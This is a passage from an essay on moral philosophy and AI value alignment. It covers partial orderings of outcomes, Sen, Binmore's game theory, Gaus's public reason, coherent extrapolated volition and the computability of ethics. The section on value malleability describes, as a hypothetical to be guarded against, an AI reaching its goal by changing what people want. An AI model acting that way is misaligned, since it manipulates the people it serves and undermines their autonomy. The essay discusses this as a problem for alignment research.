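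A utility function also specifies how much better one outcome is than another, which matters when a choice involves risk. If the golden age is worth 100 and extinction 0, a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of the golden age and a 10 per cent chance of extinction has an expected value of 90. A free country should take that gamble if the free future is worth 50 and refuse it if the free future is worth 95, even though both utility functions can rank the six futures identically. Agreement that extinction is the worst outcome is therefore not enough to protect people from a reckless ruler or machine. Dearnaley wants survival to be a hard constraint that takes priority over flourishing, which a ranking of outcomes alone cannot express.

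Dearnaley's decision to count whatever the great majority share as human values also raises a technical problem, because judgements that nine people in ten share need not form a partial ordering. For example, suppose ten equally large groups of people rank ten options. The first group ranks them from 1 to 10, the second starts with 2 and puts 1 last, the third starts with 3 and ends with 1 and 2, and so on. Nine groups then prefer option 1 to option 2, nine prefer 2 to 3, and so on through the list, but nine also prefer 10 to 1, so the majority judgements form a cycle. Real opinions are unlikely to follow such a neat pattern, and Dearnaley himself says that the ordering is messy. Still, a designer could not poll people on each pair of options and assume the answers would be consistent.

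### Options that nothing beats

A designer with a partial ordering may find that no option is best. In *Reason and Justice*, the economist Amartya Sen (2016) calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. If the golden age is out of reach, the free, close-knit and unequal futures are all maximal, but none is optimal. The corrupt future is not maximal, because the close-knit one is better.

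Coming top in the most compatible rankings does not give an option the strongest claim, because the count can depend on which other options are listed. With the golden age set aside, the close-knit future comes top in six of the 12 rankings, and the free and unequal futures come top in three each. If the list had also left out the corrupt future, there would be six rankings, and each of the three remaining futures would come top in two. The close-knit future does better in the longer list only because that list includes a worse version of it.

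Sen gives the example of Ashraf, who can stop terrorists either from destroying the empty ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Ashraf may think about this as carefully as anyone could and still conclude that neither choice is at least as good as the other. He can rank many other options, and would let Nineveh be destroyed to save the whole of Syria. Sen thinks that Ashraf can reasonably choose either of the two, and that his failure to rank them is a conclusion he has reached by reasoning. Many people will say that the thousand lives obviously matter more, but they can substitute a choice they find harder.

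An unranked pair of options is different from a tie. Gray's *Optimization and Maximization* considers someone who cannot rank saving a life against winning a cash prize, and still cannot rank them when the prize is larger. If saving the life and winning the smaller prize were equally good, winning the larger prize would have to be better than saving the life.

Sen's account of unranked pairs also conflicts with the reconstruction based on complete rankings. Each of those rankings puts either the free or the close-knit future higher, so the reconstruction treats it as settled that one of them is better, although nobody can say which. For Sen, it is false that the free future is at least as good as the close-knit one, and the reverse is also false. His account seems better if nothing in human values decides between the two futures, since it does not suggest that one is better in a way nobody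 can see. It also allows a moral realist to accept unranked pairs, because every question about which of two options is better can still have a correct answer, which is sometimes "neither, and they are not equal".

Sen developed this argument against the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in it. Rawls expected them to agree on a single set. Sen objects that the veil removes only selfish bias, and that people who do not know whether they will be rich or poor can still disagree about how much liberty to give up for greater equality. But they can agree on particular injustices without settling such disagreements first. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both argued for the abolition of slavery, though Sen imagines that Smith would have wanted a larger role for markets afterwards.

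### Why many ways of living together are stable

Even people who cared only about their own gain could keep up many different arrangements. The economist Ken Binmore explains this in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006) with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Adam and Eve each choose to play dove, which means cooperating, or hawk. Two doves get 2 each, and two hawks get 1 each. A hawk who meets a dove gets 3, and the dove gets nothing. Whatever Eve does, Adam gets 1 more by playing hawk, and the same goes for Eve. If they meet only once, the only stable outcome is that both play hawk, although both would be better off as doves. This stable outcome is called a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

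Repetition changes the result, as it does for people who return favours, provided there is no fixed last round. Let δ, the discount factor, be the present value of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It is lower for people who are impatient or who may never meet again. Suppose each plays dove until the other plays hawk, and plays hawk ever after. Cooperating for good is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). A player who switches to hawk gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

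2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. If δ is 0.9, cooperation is worth 20 and cheating is worth 12.

But steady cooperation is only one of the stable arrangements. Suppose that in every third round Adam plays hawk while Eve plays dove, and that both play dove the rest of the time. If either departs from the pattern, both play hawk from then on. Adam averages 2⅓ per round and Eve 1⅓. Eve is most tempted to rebel in the round before Adam exploits her. With δ at 0.9, she would get 12 by rebelling then and about 13.4 by complying, so she complies. The pattern is equally stable if Eve exploits Adam instead, and so is one where both play hawk for ever.

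Game theorists found the general result, known as the folk theorem, in the early 1950s. A player in this game can always secure 1 per round by playing hawk. If the players are patient enough, any pattern that gives each of them an average of more than 1 per round can be an equilibrium. *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* concludes that cooperation is feasible in societies of any size, so people's fundamental problem is choosing among the many possible arrangements.

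Stability is therefore a weak test of an ethical system. In the theorem, stability depends on the worst that the others can do to somebody who rebels. For a slave that may be torture or death, so a very cruel system can be stable. This is another reason for a semi-realist to require separately that a system be tolerable for every group.

There may also be fewer lasting arrangements than the theorem implies. Herbert Gintis objects in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* (2006) that the equilibria it describes lack dynamic stability in games with several players. Mistakes could be one cause of this instability. If each player has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake in each round, two players will both avoid mistakes in 98 per cent of rounds, but a hundred players will all avoid them in only 37 per cent. A large group that punished every mistake for ever would soon stop cooperating.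 Gintis thinks that people's evolved emotions explain much of what Binmore uses the theorem to explain. If he is right, fewer arrangements are stable, but his objection gives no reason to think that only one is, and societies with very different rules have lasted for centuries.

### Binmore on what fairness is for

If many arrangements are possible, people need some way to settle on the same one. Binmore thinks that fairness evolved for this purpose. Guests at a polite dinner party divide a scarce dish without discussing it, because they share a sense of how much each should take. That sense depends on rank as well as appetite, so a poor relation in the eighteenth century would have been in trouble for taking a large portion.

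*Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes how this fits into Binmore's wider theory, in which the conventions that last are equilibria of a society's repeated game. Conventions that waste less tend to spread, because groups compete and people copy success. This still leaves many efficient conventions, and fairness norms select among them.

Binmore expresses the norm as a formula, which he takes to match what psychologists have found about how people divide gains. An agreement is fair if

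(x_A − s_A)/w_A = (x_E − s_E)/w_E.

Here x is what each person gets under the agreement, s is what each would get without it, and w is the weight the society gives each person. A person with twice the weight should therefore gain twice as much over s. In the repeated game, s is 1 for both players. If Adam and Eve have equal weight, the fair and efficient outcome is that both always play dove and gain 1 each. But if their society gives Adam four times Eve's weight, the fair outcome is the pattern in which he exploits her every third round, so he gains 4/3 and she gains 1/3.

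The formula can therefore select a single arrangement only after the society has fixed the weights. Binmore guesses that the weights began as degrees of kinship within the family and that culture extended them to strangers. If so, they could differ between societies and change over time. The norm itself may vary too. Binmore argues that where a benign leader or strong pressure from others enforces agreements, people will tend to maximise a weighted total instead of equalising weighted gains.

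He does predict what the weights will be. In his theory, social evolution adjusts them until the fair outcome matches the bargain that rational people would strike if each used whatever power he had. Adam and Eve have the same options, so they get equal shares in their game. In a society where one group can manage without an agreement much better than another, ideas of fairness will tend to favour the stronger group. This may well be how many societies came to regard their inequalities as fair, but it gives a semi-realist no reason to approve of those inequalities.

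### Rules that everyone prefers to no rule

In *Précis*, a summary of his book *The Order of Public Reason*, Gaus starts with people who disagree deeply about what matters in life and yet make moral demands on each other. He thinks a demand has authority over a person only if that person has reason to accept the rule behind it. To find such rules, he imagines moderately idealised versions of these people, who understand the reasons their actual counterparts have. The proposed rules that all of them prefer to having no rule on the matter form the eligible set. Gaus then removes any rule if there is another eligible rule that everyone prefers to it, and calls the remaining rules the optimal eligible set.

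Suppose three neighbours share a courtyard and want a rule about noise. Amina is a nurse who works shifts, Boris plays the trumpet and Carla has a baby. They rank four possible rules and the option of having no rule.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | Silence all day | Quiet from 9 pm | Quiet from 11 pm | Quiet from 11 pm, and guests must sign a register | No rule |
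| Boris | Quiet from 11 pm | Quiet from 11 pm, and guests must sign a register | Quiet from 9 pm | No rule | Silence all day |
| Carla | Quiet from 9 pm | Quiet from 11 pm | Quiet from 11 pm, and guests must sign a register | No rule | Silence all day |

Boris and Carla would rather have no rule than silence all day, so the all-day rule is not eligible. All three neighbours prefer quiet from eleven without the register to the same rule with it, so the version with the register is eliminated too. Quiet from nine and quiet from eleven remain, and they form the optimal eligible set. Gaus holds that no rule in this set is better than any other from an impartial point of view.

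The neighbours could vote, in which case nine o'clock would win by two to one. In *Does public reason require super-majoritarian democracy?*, Ganghof considers a similar solution for whole societies, in which a legislature selects one of the eligible proposals. But somebody must then justify the procedure, and Boris might reasonably prefer to toss a coin. Gaus argues that people can arrive at a common rule without first justifying any way of choosing it. The more people follow a rule, the more a newcomer gains by following it too. If most households in the courtyard already keep quiet from nine, Boris would achieve little by acting as though the rule were eleven. Gaus says that once everyone has settled on nine, it becomes the uniquely justified rule, although eleven would have been just as good.

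The method gives great influence to whoever least needs a rule. Suppose Boris can sleep through anything and would rather have no rule than quiet from nine. Nine o'clock is then ineligible, and once the register is eliminated, only his favourite remains. He gets his way because other people's noise doesn't bother him. Similarly, in Binmore's theory, people who can manage without an agreement do better in the bargaining.

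Gaus limits this effect by dealing with the most basic matters first. He thinks everyone who wants to direct his own life has reason to accept rights to freedom and to protection from harm, and he takes these rights as given when people consider other rules. He also suggests giving each person authority over some matters, so that people don't need a common answer to them. Neighbours who disagree about religion don't need to find an eligible religion if each may decide for himself, but this works less well for noise, because neighbours can hear each other through the walls.

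### Ignorance or indeterminacy

A realist may say that the free and close-knit futures only seem unranked because nobody knows enough about them. Sen allows for this by calling an incomplete ranking tentative if more information or thought might complete it, and assertive if the gap would remain after reasoning had gone as far as it could. In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better. Sen thinks one stack very likely was better, so the donkey's problem was ignorance, but it should still have eaten one of them.

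Gray's example cannot show which kind of gap this is. A person who doesn't know which of two locked chests contains more gold still won't know after somebody adds a coin to one, even though one chest may well contain more.

Researchers can find out whether close-knit societies have fewer suicides or freer ones produce more inventions, and the answers might bring people closer to agreement. Some questions are surely open today because we lack such information. But two people could agree on all the figures and still disagree about whether being able to choose one's work is worth a lonely old age. A semi-realist thinks there may then be nothing left to discover. On this view, the requirements depend on what people want and how they react, and if these do not rank the two futures, no other fact does. A realist thinks there could still be a truth about whether the freedom is worth the loneliness,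 which at least one of the two people has missed.

People can disagree for centuries even about questions that have an answer, so the persistence of this disagreement does not show who is right. The semi-realist's argument for indeterminacy assumes that requirements depend only on human wants and reactions, so indeterminacy is not independent evidence for semi-realism. Sen's example of Ashraf helps somewhat, because it appeals to a judgement that people make before they have any theory of what moral facts are, but it will persuade only those who share that judgement.

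A society that must decide now can choose a maximal option in either case, so the difference matters more for what it does afterwards. Further research could be very valuable if the gap is due to ignorance, but it will not close the gap if there is nothing left to find out.

### Whether more facts could leave only one system

Just two more points of agreement could reduce the 12 rankings to one. If people came to agree that the corrupt future is better than the free one, and that the free one is better than the unequal one, the only possible order would be the golden age first, then the close-knit, corrupt, free and unequal futures, and finally extinction. The number of rankings open today is therefore weak evidence about how many will stay open.

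Facts about a particular society could also narrow its options without narrowing everyone's. For example, if Dearnaley's hypothetical link between danger in childhood and a preference for cohesion were real, a question might be settled for a country whose people grew up during a war but still open for a country that had long been at peace.

But knowledge can also widen the choice. In the sixteenth century, many Europeans believed that a kingdom with two religions would break apart, so religious toleration looked inadmissible. Some countries tolerated several faiths and survived, which removed the objection. Inventions can also widen the choice, by making it possible to live in ways that nobody could have considered before.

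Many rules contain quantities, which is another reason why it is unlikely that exactly one system is admissible. Human psychology is very unlikely to require quiet from nine o'clock and rule out ten past nine. A realist can accept this kind of openness without giving up much, so it does little to support semi-realism. The important question is whether very different systems are admissible. David Wong believes they are, and the variety of societies in which people seem to live tolerably well suggests the same. But this evidence covers only the systems people have tried so far, so it cannot rule out an untried system that is better than all of them.

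### Where the edge is blurred

Dearnaley recognises that the line between compatible and incompatible utility functions is not sharp. He describes a boundary region of functions that fit human intuitions with some strain, so some people may be content with them and others not. Ethical systems have the same kind of boundary, because a requirement such as "tolerable for every group" has no precise limit.

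Nobody can say exactly how much work is too much for a society to expect of children. Even so, it is clear that ten minutes a day feeding hens does a child no harm and that twelve hours a day in a mine is intolerable. The danger is that someone can argue from the first to the second in steps that each look too small to matter. Societies usually prevent this by setting a limit, such as a minimum age for employment. A society can choose a somewhat higher or lower limit, but it may have no acceptable alternative to setting one.

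### Reasons to keep the system a society has

Even if neither of two admissible systems is better, a society can have a reason to keep the one it has, because changing systems has effects of its own. It can disrupt plans that people have made around the existing rules. For example, Amina may have chosen her shifts, and Carla her baby's bedtime, because the courtyard is quiet from nine.

Gaus adds that a rule people actually follow has moral properties that a merely possible rule lacks. It creates expectations, and people can appeal to it when they make demands on each other. If the neighbours have settled on nine as the cutoff and Boris plays his trumpet at ten, Amina can point to a rule that he has reason to accept and that everyone else is keeping. If they had settled on eleven, she could not complain at ten merely because nine would have been an equally good rule.

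Such reasons can be outweighed when circumstances change. In 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Neither side is better in itself, but Sweden's neighbours drove on the right and many Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, so the change was worth the trouble. People also form plans and expectations around bad systems, including slavery. Gaus gives special standing to an established rule only if it belongs to the optimal eligible set. A semi-realist should likewise hold that a society's history can give it reason to choose one admissible system over another, but cannot make a system admissible.

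History also matters because a series of individually acceptable changes can lead to a worse system. In the example of the six futures, the free future is unranked against both the close-knit and the corrupt one. A close-knit country might therefore become a free one, and a generation later its people, tired of loneliness, might accept the corrupt arrangement. Neither change is a step down in the partial ordering, but together they replace honest judges with corrupt ones. The country can avoid this by comparing each proposal with all the available systems, including those it has given up, and not only with its current one. It would then see that its people could return to close-knit life without accepting bribery.

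## Can an idealised specification serve as the working standard?

People can want things by mistake, so a designer who works from what they want may build on their errors. Sixteenth-century opponents of religious toleration, for instance, might have accepted it if they had known that a kingdom could survive it. An idealised specification is meant to remove such errors by defining the right values as those that people would hold under ideal knowledge, reasoning and reflection. If this worked, a society could choose its ethical system by a single standard instead of relying on requirements that many systems meet.

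### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine everyone's experiences, has no special interests or attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being.

Ideal-adviser theories replace the observer with an improved version of the person who has to choose. In Peter Railton's 1986 example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk. He doesn't know he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear liquids, so on this view that is what is good for him. Michael Smith later argued that fully rational people would all want the same thing done in the same circumstances. Without some such agreement, each person would have a separate ideal adviser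 and society would have no common standard.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the idea to all of humanity, asking what goal people should give an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. He starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, and that giving him box A would not really help him.

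Extrapolating a person's volition means working out what they would want after certain improvements, of which Yudkowsky names four. People would know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes. They would think faster, and so notice a simple plan that they would otherwise have found a week later. They would be "more the people we wished we were". For example, if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified once his hatred faded, his volition does not include the murder. Finally, people would have "grown up farther together", because nobody forms values in isolation.

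The AI would model these changes for everyone alive and act where the resulting wishes agree. Yudkowsky discounts a wish that is hard to predict, contradicts itself, or would be hard for the person's present self to understand. He also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it might stop people from destroying the cheesecake there is. The strength and clarity of a wish would count as well as the number of people who share it, so a strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one of 60 per cent.

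Yudkowsky intended this only as a starting point. The AI would use the extrapolation to find out what humanity wants to replace it with, which might be a better extrapolation, a constitution or no AI at all. If people turned out to want nothing coherent, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would review the predicted outcome and could only approve or refuse it.

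Yudkowsky withdrew only part of his proposal, although critics, including Dearnaley, often repeat that he considered it obsolete almost at once. His essay does contain such a remark, but he was withdrawing some rules that belonged only to a description of a pleasant future, which he had mixed up with the starting point. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a site for which he wrote, still presents CEV as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence, provided that people can reliably align it with a very complicated goal. It also calls CEV far too difficult for a first attempt, and suggests giving the first such AI a limited task instead.

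Yudkowsky added a more pessimistic note there in 2023. It concerns a way of combining people's wishes by bargaining, in which a randomly chosen person decides everything if the talks fail. Thomas Cederborg had pointed out that this gives enormous power to anyone who wants to hurt others. Suppose 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the other 99 per cent, the expected value of failed talks is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than no future. The 1 per cent could demand almost everything in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that humans of present intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement CEV, even after long deliberation. *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, still cites CEV as an attempt to be fair to everyone, but accepts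 that people could argue endlessly about the principles involved.

### A question without an exact meaning

People who doubt CEV often conflate four complaints that need separate replies. The specification may be undefined. The process it describes may never settle. It may settle on different answers depending on the route it takes. The fourth complaint, and the only one about computation, is that the answer may exist but be impossible or impractical to compute.

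The charge that CEV is undefined is largely correct. Yudkowsky calls his own summary poetic and describes the workings of the extrapolation as "something complicated". Arbital concedes that even "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem to contain value judgements.

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that no proposal of this kind had yet satisfactorily defined human values. He describes an experiment in which children point at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and receive the tray they did not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. An observer who inferred their values from their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. What the children really want is obvious, but it is harder to tell what a man values if he desires what his religion forbids and wishes he didn't.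 Yudkowsky's third improvement favours the wish over the desire. If the wish comes from shame that others taught him, it is not obvious that satisfying it would bring him closer to his true values.

CEV also has to start from somebody's wishes, so it does not escape the question of who belongs to the society. Yudkowsky starts with the human beings now alive and lets their extrapolated wishes determine whether chimpanzees should count. He points out that a six-month-old baby may have no wish to become an ordinary adult, so extrapolating each person separately could produce something that no parent would recognise as helping a child.

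Carlsmith doubts that an inquiry is of the normal kind if its conclusion is true only because the inquiry ends there. A geologist who reasons badly will be wrong about the rock. If the right values are whatever a process of reflection produces, there is no independent fact for the process to get wrong, and it is unclear what would count as a failure. A defender can answer that people recognise some failures. Yudkowsky jokes about a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves, and nobody would accept the result as Fred's volition. Clear cases like this show that coherent extrapolated volition isn't meaningless, but they don't rule out a very large number of different procedures that could all go by that name.

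### Reflection that never settles

Even an exact procedure may never produce a final answer. Suppose that people begin with equal votes and decide, after reflection, that wiser people should have more. The wise then use their extra votes to restore equality, because they distrust privilege. With equal votes, the people again choose to favour the wise, and the cycle repeats for ever even though every step follows the procedure. Stopping after ten rounds would give the opposite answer to stopping after eleven.

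Yudkowsky says that a person cannot define wisdom as whatever he would call wisdom if he were wiser, but can start from his present self and improve the definition in steps. This process may or may not reach a steady state. If the AI finds no stable answer, Yudkowsky would want it to leave people's options open instead of guessing.

Arbital defends this policy with the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits her preferences, but a friend can still help by letting her choose from all three at once and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous. Similarly, an AI could protect humanity from extinction and leave people to make their other choices themselves. This is a good defence of CEV as emergency aid, but an ethical system has to cover more than emergencies, and many of its rules concern matters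 on which people cannot each follow their own preference.

### Three people and a valley

Dina, Emil and Farah jointly own a valley and must decide whether to farm it, keep it as forest or build a town there. Suppose they already know everything relevant and have reflected as long as anyone could wish. Dina ranks farm first, then forest, then town. Emil ranks forest first, then town, then farm. Farah ranks town first, then farm, then forest.

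Dina and Farah prefer the farm to the forest. Dina and Emil prefer the forest to the town. Emil and Farah prefer the town to the farm. So each option loses to another by two votes to one, a pattern that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If the owners vote between two options and then between the winner and the third, the result depends on which two they compare first.

| Compared first | Winner | Winner's next rival | Final choice |
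|---|---|---|---|
| Farm and forest | Farm | Town | Town |
| Forest and town | Forest | Farm | Farm |
| Town and farm | Town | Forest | Forest |

Whoever sets the order of the comparisons can get any outcome by keeping that outcome out of the first one. More knowledge won't help, because everyone in the example is already fully informed.

Strength of feeling could break the cycle if Emil cared far more than the others. But this requires a common scale for comparing different people's feelings, and the cycle remains if all three care equally. Yudkowsky's other remedy is to leave the matter open, but if the valley is already a forest, leaving it alone gives Emil his first choice.

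The order of experiences can matter for one person too. A woman who spends ten years in a convent and then ten travelling may come to miss the quiet. If she had travelled first, she might have found the convent unbearable. She has tried both lives in either case, so "what she would want if she knew what each was like" has two answers. The philosopher David Sobel raised a related difficulty in 1994. The experience of some lives depends partly on not having known any other, so nobody can try them all and compare.

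Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different stable results. If all of them are good places to live, his response is "okay. Whatever." But he worries that designers would keep trying definitions until they liked the outcome. He would allow them about three attempts, and thinks that anyone who needs sixteen should rethink the strategy.

This concession brings CEV close to semi-realism. Suppose a defender keeps only the judgements that every reasonable method of idealisation produces. Extinction will presumably still rank below both farm and forest, but farm and forest may remain unranked relative to each other. An idealised specification that gives only a partial ordering can still correct people's mistakes, but it no longer ranks all the options, which is what distinguished it from a list of requirements.

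### Whether reflection brings people together

How much an idealised specification can decide depends on how far people would agree after reflecting. Yudkowsky gives some reasons to hope for agreement. Many disagreements rest on errors of fact or poor reasoning, which the extrapolation would remove. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, because two hostile peoples wish for opposite things. People such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King wanted good for everyone, so their wishes add up.

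But shared contempt adds up too, and two hostile peoples may agree in despising a third that is too weak to resist them. Yudkowsky admits it is a real possibility that a selfish 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity would vote to exclude the remaining 20 per cent. He still refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting point, because he expects that he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong, and he thinks that programmers who fix the outcome in advance have taken over the world. His only safeguard is the judge with an off switch. A semi-realist who makes tolerability for every group a hard requirement accepts the risk of error that Yudkowsky wants to avoid, but the weak then don't have to rely on a prediction about how kind the strong would become.

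Experiments offer modest support for convergence. In a 2024 study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, an AI system drafted statements for small groups in Britain who disagreed about political questions, then revised them in response to criticism. People's opinions often moved towards a shared position. But the participants came from one country, their discussions were short, and they could endorse a statement without revising their deepest values.

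*Utility Engineering*, a 2025 study by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, found that the preferences of large language models become more alike as the models become more capable. This is weak evidence that intelligence leads to agreement, because the models learn from much of the same text, which could explain why their preferences are similar.

Other recent work is sceptical. In a 2025 paper that compares social progress to sewing a patchwork quilt, Joel Leibo and colleagues criticise what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the assumption that rational people would agree on a single ethics if they talked for long enough under ideal conditions. They think the assumption is doubtful and unnecessary, and propose that designers treat lasting disagreement as normal, adapt AI systems to particular communities and contexts, and spread authority among many institutions. In *Convergence and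 Compromise*, also from 2025, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill think it unlikely that most people will converge on the right values and be motivated to act on them. They place more hope in bargains between people whose values still differ.

This criticism is less serious for CEV than the label "convergence" suggests, because the AI is supposed to act only where people's wishes agree. It would still weaken the hope of deriving a complete ethical system from those wishes. None of this evidence comes from people who have reflected under conditions close to ideal, so it cannot show how much people would agree on if they had.

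### What no algorithm can compute and what nobody can afford

A problem is uncomputable if no algorithm solves every case of it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that such problems exist. The best known is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever.

Suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether a given program would stop on a given input. A programmer could then use H to build another program, D. When D receives a program's text, it uses H to check whether that program would stop if run on its own text. D runs for ever if H outputs yes, and stops if H outputs no. When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H outputs about it. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

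Some definitions of an ideal agent are uncomputable. Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction takes into account every program that could have produced the evidence and gives shorter ones more weight. Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, uses this method to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. No algorithm can carry out either exactly. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that no algorithm can even produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's choices, although an algorithm can do this for the choices of an agent whose expected reward is almost as high. A theory that defined right action as whatever AIXI would do, given a perfect measure of moral value, would therefore be uncomputable.

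In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem to argue that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. This is less alarming than it sounds, because an engineer has to check only one program and can write it in a way that makes checking easier.

Nobody has proved that CEV is uncomputable, and its description is too loose to allow a proof, because it doesn't specify the inputs and outputs exactly. Some precise versions would certainly be computable, such as a simulation of eight billion brains over 50 years at a fixed level of detail. A version that asked for the opinions people would hold once they had stopped changing their minds for good might not be, because there may be no general way to tell whether they would ever stop.

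A computable problem can still be intractable, meaning that solving it would take more time or computing power than anyone has. A natural way to resolve a cycle like the valley's is to choose the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual preferences between pairs of options. The valley has three options, so there are only six rankings to check, and three of them tie. With 20 options, a computer that checked a billion rankings a second would need 77 years, and with 25 it would need about 490 million years. Cleverer methods can handle 25 options easily, but the problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that stayed fast as the number of options grew would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known.

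In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2024), Jakob Stenseke examined decision problems from the main schools of ethics: consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, theories based on duties and rules, and theories based on virtuous character. Most of the problems ran into serious computational difficulties because of the number of combinations, uncertainty, or the need to anticipate other people's choices. Such results usually concern the hardest cases, so everyday moral problems may still be manageable. But rejecting utilitarianism does not avoid the difficulty, since checking whether a plan obeys a set of rules can also be very hard.

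### Values that change under the AI's influence

Dearnaley raises a problem that would remain even if an AI could read everyone's present values perfectly. Suppose the AI's goal is to give people what they want, whatever that turns out to be. What they want depends partly on their upbringing, education and entertainment, all of which a capable AI would influence. It could therefore achieve its goal by changing what people want instead of changing the world to satisfy them.

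AI researchers often expect an intelligent agent to protect its goals, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. Dearnaley points out that this does not guard against changes in the wants that the AI's goal refers to, because the goal itself would stay the same. Similarly, someone whose goal is to wear the latest fashion can replace her entire wardrobe without changing that goal.

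Even if we consult only values that no AI has influenced, those values come from some upbringing, and Dearnaley finds no neutral one. A hunter-gatherer childhood may be closest to the conditions in which people evolved, but people raised that way would have no opinion on most modern questions, and hunter-gatherer societies differ from one another. Values recorded just before superhuman AI arrived would reflect that period's prejudices and its naivety about later inventions. Averaging over everyone who has ever lived would give most of the weight to people who died before modern science, since only about one in 14 is alive now.

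*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in values, as any solution must. An AI should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Dearnaley would disregard changes that come from lies, terror, trauma or addiction. This excludes the worst methods, but an AI could still change people's values a great deal through persuasion, schooling and fashion.

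The problem also affects CEV, because the AI would have to predict how people would develop together. Their culture would depend on discoveries by AI systems as capable as the one making the prediction. Dearnaley observes that if that AI could simulate those systems accurately, much faster and at similar cost, people would use the simulation instead. Small errors would also grow. If errors doubled every ten years, for example, a 100-year forecast would magnify an error in the starting data about a thousandfold, and a 200-year forecast about a millionfold. Dearnaley concludes in *AI, Alignment, and Ethics* that society together with its AI will always be computationally intractable and so unpredictable in the long term.

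This argument rests on the general behaviour of chaotic systems and is not a theorem like Turing's. Nobody has a model of cultural change that could be used to calculate how quickly errors grow. Dearnaley himself notes that climate is easier to predict than weather. Similarly, an AI might be able to predict that people in 200 years will still hate pain, but not what their marriage customs will be.

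Genetic engineering could weaken even that prediction. Dearnaley imagines that psychopathy is largely genetic and that parents can have the relevant genes edited in their children. Most people would welcome this. Within a few generations there would be no psychopaths, a minority with very different values, and an AI that served human values would no longer take theirs into account. He fears that a long series of such changes, each popular at the time, could end with beings we would not recognise as human.

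Dearnaley tentatively proposes resolving any remaining choice according to the instincts of a species that could survive in the wild with Stone Age tools. This would prevent engineers from installing arbitrary wants, but a designer who works from what people want has no reason to give evolution that much authority. Dearnaley himself says that the area needs much more thought.

### A standard that nobody can consult

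A defender of idealised specifications can accept that they are intractable and still hold that a standard of correctness need not be a procedure for finding the right answer. Because chess is finite, every position has a best move, though for most positions no person or computer can work it out with certainty. Players are still right to say that they may have missed it. *What is ambitious value learning?* similarly separates the problem of defining the behaviour people want from an AI from the problem of computing it, and so allows definitions that are hopelessly impractical, even ones that need infinite computing power.

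A standard of this kind can account for moral errors that nobody has noticed. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* says the theory is meant, in part, to preserve the intuition that something can be wrong even if nobody knows it. Yudkowsky wants a starting point that would have let people in a slave-holding age discover that they were wrong, and he expects our descendants to be horrified by something we do now. A semi-realist can also criticise a widely accepted system, but has little to say to someone who suspects that a practice is wrong even though it meets every requirement anyone has thought of.

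The comparison with chess answers the objection that the ideal is too hard to compute, but not the other three objections. Chess has exact rules, so its best moves exist whether or not anyone finds them. If "were more the people we wished we were" has no exact meaning, even a perfect computer would have nothing definite to calculate. If reflection never reaches a stable conclusion, or reaches different ones by different routes, there may be no right answer to find. So the ideal can serve as a standard only where its meaning is clear enough and the reasonable ways of reflecting lead to the same conclusion.

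Defenders can also argue that approximations are enough. Yudkowsky never expected a perfect simulation, which he thinks quantum randomness would prevent. He imagines an AI that is 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of extrapolated humanity would support some measure, and thinks this might suffice for first aid to civilisation. People similarly accept opinion polls that interview only a sample of the population.

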